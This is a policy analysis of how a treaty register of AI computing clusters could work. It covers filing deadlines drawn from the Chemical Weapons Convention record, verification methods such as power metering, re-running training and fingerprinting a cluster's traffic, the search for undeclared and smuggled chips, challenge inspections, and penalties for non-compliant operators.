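The Chemical Weapons Convention has had regular filing dates since 1997, so it gives the best evidence of how punctually states would register computing clusters. Each state must declare its past activities within 90 days of the end of the year, normally by 31 March. Plans for the coming year's work with Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group, are due at least 90 days before the year begins, by 2 October. Plans for plants that make or use Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals are due at least 60 days before, by 1 November.

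In most years, between three-quarters and four-fifths of states with something to declare meet the deadline for reporting past activities. The figures below come from OPCW (2022, 2023, 2024), its January 2025 *Status Report*, and its *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

| Year of activity | States that declared activities | On time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
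| 2020 | 88 | 66 | 75% |
| 2021 | 82 | 67 | 82% |
| 2022 | 85 | 68 | 80% |
| 2023 | 88 | 68 | 77% |
| 2024 | 90 | 69 | 77% |

These percentages overstate how punctual states are. A state counts as on time if any one part of its declaration meets the deadline, even if the rest comes later. An early count also leaves out states that have not yet filed. Two months after the deadline for 2024, the share on time appeared to be 83%, according to OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). It fell to 77% as seven more declarations came in over the following ten months.

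Of the 21 states that missed the deadline for 2024 declarations, ten filed within 30 days of it. Belgium was one day late, Ireland two and Singapore four. Kuwait's declaration is dated 30 March 2026, almost exactly a year late.

States are more punctual with forecasts. For 2026, 35 of 37 states with Schedule 2 or 3 plants filed on time, as did 21 of 24 states with Schedule 1 facilities. This is probably because these states have substantial chemical industries and officials who file every year. If so, states would be more punctual under an AI register with a high threshold than under one with MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which would bring in many states with only a few small clusters.

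Reminders have helped slowly, if at all. In November 2007 the OPCW's Executive Council formally asked states to file on time. For that year's activities, 47 states filed late, and the number stayed between 34 and 44 for the next five years. It later fell to eight for 2018 activities but rose to 28 for 2019 activities, which were due just as the COVID-19 pandemic began.

A two-day delay in declaring last year's chemical production does little harm, but in two days 100,000 H100s could complete six forbidden training runs. If registration depended on states meeting a deadline, a fifth of them would probably miss it by at least a few days. It would be safer to require operators to file before switching on a cluster, so that a late form delays the operator instead of leaving the regulator uninformed. The operator would need only an automatic receipt, which the filing system could issue as soon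 as the entry was complete. This would still be registration and not licensing, because no official would have to approve anything.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states with nothing to declare do not have to file, though eleven did so voluntarily for 2024. About 90 of the convention's 193 parties sent nothing, and the OPCW could not tell from this whether they had no relevant industry or had neglected the form. An AI register should avoid this gap by requiring countries with no covered clusters to submit a short statement saying so. If a cluster were discovered later, the regulator could then also show that the country had made a false declaration.

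### Clusters that already exist

Clusters already running on the day the treaty takes effect cannot register before they are switched on. MIRI's ban on large training runs would apply from that day, but for up to 120 days the regulator might not know where these clusters are. In that time, about 244 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run at the speed used in the table.

Within the 120 days, states must both list their clusters and gather the chips into declared facilities. According to MIRI's notes to Article V, locating large data centres could take days or weeks, while gathering the chips may take longer because states might have to build more data-centre space. States could file a list of where the chips are now, without waiting for new buildings, and update it as the chips move.

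The notes describe a staged alternative in which data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to be declared and centralised in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. This is clearly better for a register than a single deadline, because the largest sites are the most dangerous and the easiest to find, and about a hundred of them hold roughly half of the world's AI compute.

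MIRI worries that stages might give states more opportunities to hide chips. A government could split a site of 12,000 H100s into two parts and gain several months. But if the last stage still ends on day 120, nobody gets more time than under the single deadline, and the owners of large sites get much less. The schedule, combined with the rules for new clusters, might look like this.

| H100-equivalents | Already running when the treaty takes effect | New cluster |
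|---|---|---|
| Above 100,000 | Full entry by day 10 | Notice of plans, then full entry before switch-on |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Full entry by day 40 | Notice of plans, then full entry before switch-on |
| 100 to 10,000 | Full entry by day 120 | Full entry before switch-on |
| 16 to 100 | Full entry by day 120 | Full entry within 7 days of switch-on |

Entries must reach the international regulator by these dates. Operators would have to file earlier to give the national authority time to compare their entries with sales records. For the 120-day deadline, a government might ask for entries by day 90. It could do little checking in the first 10 days, but the very large sites are few and well known.

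Owners might start hiding chips before the treaty takes effect, which is often years after governments sign. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. To discourage hiding, the regulator could ask each owner to report in the first register what it held on the day its government signed and on the day of filing, and what happened to any chips that left in between. Some owners would lie, but they would have to invent a buyer or a destination, which the regulator could check.

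For a state that joins late, the registration period should begin when the treaty takes effect for that state. MIRI's text sets the deadline at 120 days after the treaty enters into force. Read literally, that would make a government that joined three years later almost three years overdue on its first day.

A grace period also makes sense for small owners who did not know about the rule. A university department with 24 H100s might never have heard of the treaty, and the regulator would rather have it register two months late than scare it out of registering at all. A company with 10,000 chips could not plausibly claim that it did not know.

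### Late and corrected entries

MIRI's draft requires each update to be accurate but has no procedure for asking for more time or correcting a mistake. The closest equivalent is its dispute process. If another state raises a concern, the website version gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. Five days is shorter than the 90 days the OPCW allows for clarifying a declaration, but longer than the three days that 10,000 H100s would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

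The deadline for correcting an entry should depend on how serious the error is. An operator who finds 500 working H100s missing from its entry should report them within a day, because that many missing chips are equivalent to an unregistered cluster. A mistyped serial number can wait for the next update. The regulator should keep both the old and new entries, with their dates. A correction made after inspectors have announced a visit should not count as voluntary, because operators could otherwise leave chips out and add them only before an inspection.

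The OPCW asks states to warn it early if they expect to be late, but few do. Denmark was the only state to do so for 2024, when 21 states missed the deadline. A cluster register could encourage early warnings by allowing one short extension, perhaps of ten days, to states that request it before the deadline. The extension would apply only to routine updates, and a new cluster would still have to wait for its receipt.

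The OPCW looks for missing declarations by comparing each year's filers with the previous year's. In 2025 it wrote to eight states that had declared activities for 2023 but filed nothing for 2024. An AI regulator could run the same check on individual clusters. If an entry disappeared between updates, the regulator would ask whether the owner had sold the chips, shut them down or shrunk the cluster below the threshold.

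### Emergencies

An owner can't give fourteen days' notice before moving chips out of a flooding data centre, so both versions of MIRI's draft let owners move chips first for reasons of safety or security and have the regulator verify the move afterwards. The owner must then give notice "as soon as practicable", which is vague enough that an operator who wanted to hide some chips could delay it for weeks.

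The formula gives a rough idea of how much delay is tolerable. If notice came 14 days late, about 2,100 H100s could already have completed a forbidden run at their new site. With a 48-hour limit, finishing the run before notice was due would take about 14,600, more than anyone is likely to move and reconnect in a hurry. The first notice could be one line with the number of chips and their destination, and the serial numbers could follow within a week.

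War is harder to plan for, since an operator may have good reason to keep the chips' location secret. A temporary wartime exception could become permanent. Iran stopped IAEA inspections at its bombed nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors had still not returned 17 months later. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) notes that by June 2026 the agency could not report the size or location of Iran's stock of enriched uranium. An emergency exception for clusters should expire after perhaps 30 days unless the executive council renews it, so that the state has to argue for each extension instead of just not filing.

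### When the regulator falls behind

Strict deadlines for owners are of limited use if the regulator cannot read what they send. That is likely with MIRI's single date for the first register, because most states would probably file in the last few days. Staged deadlines would spread out the work. For later updates, the regulator could give each state its own date in the quarter. With 6,400 small clusters, a plausible number under MIRI's threshold, staff would then receive about 70 updates a day instead of all of them at once.

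Under the website version's rules for training runs, a run is approved if the ISIA does not respond in time. This protects developers from a slow agency, but an overloaded ISIA would approve runs nobody has examined. A government could even create a backlog deliberately by sending hundreds of trivial reports shortly before the one it cared about. The ISIA can prevent unexamined approvals by asking for more time, but the draft does not limit how often it may do so, and a developer's only remedy is to appeal to the agency's head or the executive council against "excessive" delay.

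The version by Scher and colleagues avoids accidental approval by requiring written consent. But without a time limit, either the United States or China could delay a rival's project indefinitely by not completing the paperwork. A better rule might allow one 30-day extension, after which the regulator would have to let the run start or refuse it with reasons. For runs close to 10²⁴ FLOP, the regulator's silence should probably never count as approval, because a large cluster could finish such a run within hours of the deadline.

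Chip transfers could produce a much larger backlog. If the world's AI compute grew from about 15 million to 32 million H100-equivalents between January and September 2026, as Epoch AI's estimates imply, owners were installing around 70,000 a day. At that pace, about a million H100-equivalents would be inside the 14-day notice period at any time. The ISIA could watch a sample of shipments, because it would only need the opportunity to watch each one, but the Coalition Technical Body would have to approve them all. A shortage of staff could leave new chips in warehouses. Automatic approval for routine shipments between registered sites would prevent most of that delay and let inspectors spend their time on unfamiliar buyers and addresses.

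## Checking the register: false declarations and missing clusters

An entry can be complete and on time but still false. An operator might report a training run as serving customers, run an extra job that it never reports, or leave a site off the register. A method that solves one of these problems may not help with another. For example, a power meter can help show that a registered cluster did more work than its operator declared, but inspectors can only install one in a building they know about.

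### Three questions for the regulator

Baker and colleagues build their framework around this difference. Their first three questions concern the truth and completeness of the filings: whether declared uses are true, whether declared clusters also have undeclared uses, and whether undeclared clusters exist. The fourth is whether a declared job is forbidden, since an operator may declare one honestly and hope that nobody notices. Answering it requires testing the model, its data or its code.

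A state that wants to cheat will choose the kind of cheating that inspectors are least likely to detect. If the regulator would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of undeclared clusters, it would catch such a state only about 20% of the time, and better meters at declared sites would not change that. Small violations of different kinds can also add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this with a buffer, such as setting the limit for each kind of violation at half the total that the regulator wants to rule out.

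Their framework covers only large operations, which they define as thousands of chips working for several months. At 40% of peak speed, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, 15 times the training limit in MIRI's draft. Methods good enough to find operations that large could still miss a smaller run that MIRI wants to prevent.

### Six layers of evidence

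Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists and sorted more than twenty methods into six layers, each a set of similar methods that could answer all the questions on its own. States would combine several layers so that the whole system doesn't fail if one layer does.

| Layer | What inspectors would get | What it should catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of each chip's work | False or missing job declarations | Current chips are probably not secure against a state |
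| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips | Jobs that do not match the declaration | The best version needs redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors and re-running | Power and heat readings, and a repeat of some declared work | False results and unexplained chip time | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Any breach that many people know about | Depends on how many know, and how loyal they are |
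| Interviews | Answers from staff | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources, data from computer networks | Breaches by a state that refuses to cooperate | Other states cannot easily check it |

The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, so states could use them soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The human layers would also protect the technical ones, since tampering with a meter or a chip design usually takes several people, any of whom might reveal it.

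The first three layers are much better at checking known sites than at finding unknown ones. To deal with undeclared clusters, the chip layer would need chips that stop working without the regulator's permission. The two layers that use external devices would need either sealed servers with a similar lock or a record of where each chip has gone since it left the factory.

### People and meters at a declared site

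Inspectors can start with simple checks, such as counting racks, comparing serial numbers with the entry and making sure that the cables match the declared links. Baker and colleagues also propose adopting a practice of the IAEA, whose inspectors check a nuclear plant's design during construction. At a data centre, the same check could reveal a room that is not on the plans.

Scher and colleagues want continuous checking at every covered cluster, using whatever mix of inspectors, cameras, sensors and chip features the Coalition Technical Body chooses. They point to the IAEA, which has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. At that rate, a hundred large data centres would need about 200 inspectors, but 6,400 small clusters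 would need nearly 13,000. The number of inspectors needed is a good practical reason for MIRI's plan to gather small clusters into fewer buildings.

Power meters are cheap and already common, but they measure work indirectly. Inspectors would estimate how much electricity the declared jobs should have used and compare that with the meter reading. On a large cluster, a 1% error in the estimate is enough to hide a forbidden run. Ansari notes that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use, and calls for such a study before regulators rely on the method.

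According to Ansari, software that recognises AI training from such signals has reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs in data centres whose operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to mislead it.

The software would raise many false alarms even if the cluster's operator had declared it honestly. Suppose that 10 of the cluster's 1,000 jobs are training runs, and that the software misclassifies 5% of training runs and 5% of other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 harmless jobs, so more than four in five alarms would be false. It could still help inspectors choose which jobs to examine.

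Network taps give more detail because the data that chips exchange depends on the job they are doing. The most complete version would tap every link between chips, including links built into the chip's package, so manufacturers would have to redesign that hardware. A tap between servers is easier to add but misses everything that happens inside each server. Baker and colleagues think inspectors might need a sensor or tap for every chip to achieve small margins of error, which would mean making and installing millions of devices.

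The regulator could also make a cluster easier to check by restricting it to links too slow for large training runs. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires the operator to switch the chips off if the Coalition Technical Body still cannot get enough assurance. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is off much more easily than what a working chip is computing.

### Re-running a sample of the work

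Inspectors can test a declaration by repeating part of the job. During training, the developer would regularly save the model's weights and record which data it used next. Inspectors would choose some of the intervals between saves at random, load the weights saved at the start of each one, and repeat the training with the declared code and data. If the declaration is accurate, the result should closely match the weights saved at the end of that interval.

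Inspectors can detect extensive falsification by repeating a small sample of a run. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 intervals and falsifies 20 of them. If inspectors repeat 100 intervals at random, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one false interval. If only one is false, the chance drops to 10%. Repeating a tenth of every large run would be expensive, so inspectors would probably check fewer intervals and be less likely to find false ones.

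The inspectors and the operator must both accept the computers that do the re-running. Baker and colleagues propose separate "trusted clusters". The inspectors would supply and secure the machines so that the operator could not rig the test. The operator would control what left the building, ideally letting out only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail", so that the inspectors could not take its model.

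Repeated AI computations often differ slightly, so a test that re-runs declared jobs has to allow some mismatch, and a dishonest operator might be able to produce records that pass without having done the declared work. Researchers have proposed extra tests to catch this, but Ansari still lists the whole method among those that need research and development. Re-running also can't detect jobs that the operator left out, so Baker and colleagues pair it with power and other physical measurements, which show whether the declared jobs account for all the chip time.

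### Checks built into the chip

A chip could in principle record its own work. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which result. It could also make it hard for the operator to delete a certificate or avoid creating one. This method would give inspectors the most detail, because they would not have to infer the chip's work from outside.

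The operator owns the chip and can tamper with it in private. In 2020, a researcher with a laptop broke the protection of an Intel security module that had a high official rating. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after the chip is made. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world's stock is now several times larger.

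The UK AI Security Institute has piloted one part of this approach, confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. The institute and its partners, Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined, were able to run safety tests on an AI system without exposing their secrets to each other. But they all wanted the pilot to work, so it provides little evidence of how the technology would perform against a hostile government.

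### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every data link between a cluster and the outside world. Neither the operator nor the inspectors would have to trust the other's chips. The device would calculate a digital fingerprint of each piece of traffic and send only the fingerprints, with the time, to the inspectors. The operator would have to keep a full copy of the traffic.

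Later, the inspectors would pick some fingerprints and ask for the data behind them. The operator would send it to a secure facility, which would check that the data matched the fingerprints and repeat the declared work to see whether the output was the same. If the operator had trained a secret model, moving it out of the cluster would create traffic that didn't match any declared job.

The operator also needs to know that the device is not sending the operator's secrets to the inspectors. The design uses optical splitters, simple parts that divide the light in a fibre without a processor. The operator could use one to read everything on the inspectors' line and calculate the same fingerprints for itself.

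Inspectors can limit their work by checking a random sample of records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding a false one, regardless of the total traffic. If only one record in 100,000 is false, the same number of checks has a 3% chance, and inspectors would need about 300,000 checks to raise that to 95%.

The device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months with fairly inexpensive parts, and they want the final design to work for clusters of 100,000 chips or more. The device would make the results of a secret training run hard to remove from the cluster, but it would not stop the run itself. It also depends on guards or cameras to ensure that no other link or storage device leaves the building. It does not help with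 undeclared sites, which the proposal expressly leaves out.

### What states could use today

Ansari rates 20 hardware methods on a four-step scale. The top rating, "currently deployable", requires a working prototype or a system already in use. The next three ratings are for methods that need ordinary engineering, methods that need research, and ideas with no clear way to build them. The table combines some of these ratings with the fingerprinting device.

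| Method | Stage | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | In use in other industries | Enough inspectors |
| Cloud companies' usage records | In use for billing | Records from privately owned clusters |
| Power metering | In use, but only as a rough guide | A known false-alarm rate |
| Software that recognises training | Tested with cooperative operators | Tests against dishonest ones |
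| Checking a chip's location by signal delay | Needs engineering | A network of reference servers |
| Confidential computing on AI chips | On sale, with a small pilot completed | Proven security across a whole cluster |
| Proof of training by re-running | Needs research | A secure and efficient procedure |
| Counting operations inside a chip | Designed | A tamper-resistant prototype |
| Fingerprinting all outside traffic | Designed | A working device |
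| Shared cryptographic control of training runs | Idea only | A prototype, and agreement on who holds the keys |

The location check would be particularly useful for a register because it could confirm that a chip was roughly at its registered location. The chip would answer coded messages from several servers at known locations. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, and that setting up and running the system for several years would cost less than $1 million. The system could not find a chip whose owner had never connected it.

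The methods that would help a treaty most are generally the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chip-based mechanisms, and another four years before enough chips have them. A register that starts sooner would depend mainly on inspectors, meters and records. It could still be useful. Ansari argues that, as with nuclear safeguards, it would be enough for tampering to leave signs that inspectors could recognise, even if the system did not make it impossible.

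### Finding a cluster that nobody declared

An undeclared cluster has no register entry to compare with its meter readings, so inspectors have to start their search with traces that its owner cannot easily avoid leaving. Scher and colleagues used their judgement, rather than trials, to rate how useful different traces are to international inspectors.

| Source of evidence | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
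|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat useful | No rating | No rating |
| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | No rating | No rating | No rating |
| Human sources and interviews | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Black-market monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
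| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |

**Satellites and electricity.** A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents usually has a large building, an electrical substation and a strong heat signature. An H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city and needs heavy transmission lines. Even public satellite images show such lines running to aluminium smelters and desalination plants. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every smelter to check that none has become a data centre.

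These methods work less well as chips become more efficient, because the same computing capacity needs less electricity and a smaller building. They also become less useful if developers can train a model across many small sites. Baker and colleagues think tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers could still work when sites are small.

Epoch AI, which has none of a government's powers, estimates that its public database of large data centres covers about 46% of the world's AI compute, though this figure is rather uncertain. Most of the rest is probably in ordinary data centres that aren't secret, but a government looking for a hidden cluster would first have to rule out thousands of those sites.

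Sales records are probably the best starting point for finding smaller clusters, since few companies make advanced AI chips. The regulator would search the records for buyers with no matching entry in the register.

Smuggling shows how incomplete sales records can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China, in breach of American export controls. That would be about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's, but the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

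Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. First, it added up alleged cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000. Adjusting for false claims and undetected smuggling raised this to about 530,000. Two large cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Second, it estimated how many dealers sold restricted chips inside China and how many chips each one sold, which gave about 700,000. The rough agreement between the two results is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because both methods rely on guesses about hidden trade.

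The detection rate for smuggled chips may be the most worrying number for a register. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators have noticed about a quarter of these chips, though the true share could be as low as 10% or as high as 80%. A register should detect a larger share, because buyers would have to account for their chips. But many of the smuggled chips disappeared before buyers had this duty, and the regulator would have to find them afterwards.

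Large AI projects involve many potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres.

The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of 300 people had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. The real odds could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Automation will also reduce the number of people who need to know.

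Both versions of MIRI's draft are meant to make reporting less dangerous. Article X of the *If Anyone Builds It* version would require states to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or similar protection, travel documents and safe transport. It would also let whistleblowers report anonymously. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear safeguards system has no comparable protection against retaliation by an informant's own government. They are more cautious about paying for information, because a state may see it as bribing its citizens to betray it.

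Baker and colleagues would add regular meetings between staff and inspectors, so that employees could speak to an inspector without drawing attention by asking for a meeting. Inspectors could also interview staff and compare their accounts. Better lie detectors might make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, since governments could abuse the technology.

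**National intelligence.** International agencies usually have no spies. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Both versions of MIRI's draft therefore expect states to share what they find, though neither requires them to spy for the regulator. Both also forbid states to interfere with each other's satellites and similar tools, or to deliberately hide things from them.

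This gives the largest powers an advantage. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the Coalition Technical Body would pass everything it received to the United States and China, and each would run its own verification effort. A smaller state would depend on the two rivals to watch each other closely and report honestly, and would have less protection if both decided to ignore the same violation.

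Small clusters would take longest to find. Scher and colleagues allow up to two years to track down everything between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, although their Article V requires a complete register within 120 days. Many states would therefore probably file an incomplete first register without intending to deceive. An inspector who found an unregistered cluster of 30 chips in the first year would have little reason to suspect a secret project.

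### Working out how many chips are missing

Apart from searching for buildings, the regulator can count chips. If P is the total that factories have produced, R the total in the register and D the total that inspectors have certified as destroyed, the number unaccounted for is

U = P − R − D

All four should be in H100-equivalents, so that fast and slow chips can be compared. Suppose factories have produced 32 million H100-equivalents, which is about the world's stock implied by Epoch AI's September 2026 figures. The other numbers in this example are invented.

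| Item | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Produced | 32.0 million |
| Registered | 30.0 million |
| Certified as destroyed | 0.5 million |
| **Unaccounted for** | **1.5 million** |
| On the way to new owners | 1.0 million |
| In groups too small to register | 0.3 million |
| **Still unexplained** | **0.2 million** |

The first gap has mostly ordinary causes, chiefly chips on their way to new owners. The remaining 200,000 chips could be spare parts, clerical errors or a secret cluster twice the threshold in the American order. At 40% of peak speed, such a cluster could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half hours.

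The calculation subtracts one very large number from another, so a small percentage error in either can be larger than the answer. If factories had really produced 1% fewer chips, the unexplained total would be minus 120,000, which would mean owners had registered chips that do not exist. If they had produced 1% more, the total would be 520,000.

| Error in the production total | Chips it could hide | Time for those chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
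|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 million | 26 minutes |
| 1% | 320,000 | 2 hours |
| 0.1% | 32,000 | 22 hours |
| 0.01% | 3,200 | 9 days |

A 5% error in the world total could hide a site larger than Colossus 2, and public estimates do contain errors of that size. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 Epoch removed about a million H100-equivalents from its world total, around 5%, after finding that it had not subtracted some of Oracle's chips properly. A regulator with the makers' own records should be more accurate than researchers working from public information. But to rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, its world total would have to be correct to within 0.03%.

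With serial numbers, the regulator could match the makers' list of chips against the register instead of subtracting totals, and it would know the model, date and first buyer of each missing chip. An unexplained gap of 200,000 chips might be about 20 spare chips at each of 10,000 sites, or it might include 190,000 chips that one company bought in the same month. Totals alone wouldn't distinguish these cases, and only the second is a good reason to send inspectors.

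A balance for a single company is also more accurate than one for the whole world. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips by November 2025, but NVIDIA catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents because many were newer models. Some of them allegedly went to China, but this is unproven, and Epoch AI allows that none may have. Still, an inspector could use these figures to decide which company to question and roughly how many chips to ask about.

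The regulator would also need accurate production figures. For NVIDIA's chips, it could compare the company's records with those of TSMC and the firms that make the chips' memory. Other countries would find it harder to check the output of China's own chip makers from public or foreign records. MIRI's draft would therefore put monitors in the factories and stop production of AI chips wherever monitoring was not possible. Without access to factories, the chip balance would be much more convincing for American designs than for Chinese ones.

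### Challenge inspections

When records or satellite images point to a suspicious building, someone has to look inside. A challenge inspection lets one government request a short-notice visit to a site in another country. Scher and colleagues say they modelled their version on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives every party the right to request an inspection of any facility or location in another party's territory.

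| | MIRI's website version | Scher and colleagues | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Majority of a 15-member council | The United States and China must both agree | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object within 12 hours |
| Access | Within 24 hours of the call | Within 24 hours of the call | Up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country |
| Yearly limit | 20 in each party's territory | 20 in each party's territory | None |

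MIRI's two versions differ on who can block an inspection. Under *Article III* of the *If Anyone Builds It* version, eight of the 15 members could approve an inspection in any party's territory, including that of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. In the version by Scher and colleagues, either of the two leading countries could block an inspection of its own sites. Most of the world's frontier AI development happens in those two countries. Independent intelligence might still convince one of them that the other was cheating, but the accused country could still keep inspectors out.

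The chemical convention makes inspections easier to start, because a requested inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 council members vote to stop it. But access is slower. It can take 108 hours, long enough for 10,000 H100s to finish a forbidden training run and begin another. 100,000 H100s would need only seven hours, so they could finish a run even within MIRI's 24 hours.

A day's delay matters less if inspectors are looking for the cluster itself. An operator can delete files quickly, but would struggle to remove thousands of chips and their cables and cooling equipment in 24 hours. Under the version in *If Anyone Builds It*, officials could also watch the site during that time and search people and vehicles as they left. Challenge inspections are therefore better at finding missing clusters than at proving what a declared cluster was recently used for.

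The limit of 20 visits a year could be too low for a large country. If satellite images and power records revealed 100 suspicious sites, the regulator would need five years to visit them all. It would have to rule out most of them first by asking the national authority for documents or an ordinary visit. The draft also requires both the accused state and the state making the request to approve the inspectors. The regulator would keep lists of approved people to avoid an argument over each team, but a state that approved very few could still delay inspections.

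The chemical convention's record gives little evidence about how well such inspections work, because no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The threat of inspection may have been enough to deter cheating, but it seems at least as likely that governments did not want to make a public accusation, risk finding nothing and then face a request in return. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, did ask for a special inspection in North Korea in 1993 on the basis of intelligence, but the government refused.

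The regulator could make short-notice visits less insulting by choosing some sites at random, so that a visit doesn't imply an accusation. Every party with large clusters would have to accept a few random visits each year, to declared data centres and to other buildings with large power supplies. These visits would give inspectors regular practice and show the regulator how many honest sites have errors in their entries. The regulator needs that figure to judge whether a discrepancy of 500 chips is unusual.

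## What happens to those who do not comply

Suppose inspectors find 10,000 H100s in a warehouse that is not on the register. If the operator hid the chips from its own government, that country's police and courts should handle the case. If the government helped hide them, the case is a dispute between states, and no court can simply punish a state with a fine or a prison sentence.

### Whose breach it is

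An operator can break a registration law by filing late, leaving out required fields, giving false information or not registering at all. A state can break the treaty by not sending its register, altering entries, refusing inspectors, running a secret cluster or failing to act against an operator it knows is breaking the law.

International organisations can seldom punish companies. The European Commission is the main exception, because the EU's member states have given it the power to fine firms directly. The International Criminal Court can try individuals but not companies. National law therefore has to create the offences for operators. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, obliges each party to pass criminal laws that apply the treaty's bans to people and companies on its territory.

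Article IX of MIRI's draft, in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version, requires each party to have a domestic agency that can penalise forbidden research, and to change its laws if necessary. The draft has no similar clause for false entries or unregistered clusters. Article V only obliges the state to "ensure" that covered clusters are in declared facilities, so a government could set the fine for a hidden cluster at $100 and claim to have complied.

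Read literally, "ensure" also puts a state in breach if a company hides 24 H100s from officials who have done everything reasonable to find them. Those officials would have a reason to keep quiet about any hidden cluster they discovered. It would be fairer and safer to judge a state by what its authorities knew or should have known, and what they did next. A government that found the chips, switched them off and told the regulator would have complied, but not if it had known about them for a month before acting.

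### A ladder for operators

National law could give the authority five responses of increasing severity: a correction notice, a fine, the loss of chip supply or cloud contracts, a shutdown order, and prosecution. The authority would start with a correction notice for honest mistakes but go straight to prosecution for deliberate concealment.

| Breach | Example | First response | If the operator does not comply |
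|---|---|---|---|
| Late | A routine update is five days overdue | Correction notice | Daily fine |
| Incomplete | The entry omits the links between chips | Correction notice with a short deadline | Fine, and no new chips until the entry is complete |
| False | The operator declares inference but trains a model | Fine, loss of new chips and an inspection | Shutdown and prosecution |
| Unregistered | 10,000 H100s are missing from the register | Shutdown until inspectors have visited | Prosecution and seizure of the chips |

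How penalties increase with the seriousness of the violation matters as much as the maximum penalty. If an operator faced closure for filing a week late, it might decide never to file, because it would be punished no more severely for hiding the cluster than for admitting to it. Penalties should be set so that a late filer is always better off coming forward.

**Correction notices** work only if they have a deadline. The notice should identify the missing field, give the operator perhaps a week to supply it, and state the fine for missing the deadline. This will usually be enough to get a university with a few servers to comply.

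**Fines** should depend on the size of the cluster. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill the US Senate has not debated, would fine companies at least $1 million a day for breaking its rules, according to LegisLetter. If a register copied this flat amount, a laboratory with 24 H100s would owe more in one day than its chips cost, while the owner of Colossus 2 would pay less than a dollar a day for each H100-equivalent.

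A fine of $10 a day per H100-equivalent would cost a laboratory with 24 H100-equivalents $240 a day and the operator of a 100,000-chip cluster $1 million a day. This might be too low for a commercial operator. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, it can earn $48 a day, so a cloud company could keep paying the fine and still make money. The rate should therefore rise above the chip's likely earnings once the operator has ignored a correction notice.

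**Shutdown orders** protect people as well as punish the operator. Both versions of MIRI's draft would let the international body have chips switched off if it cannot verify their use, even if no one has done anything wrong. A national authority would need a similar power over unregistered clusters. Appeals would have to come after the order, because a large cluster could otherwise finish a forbidden run before the appeal was decided.

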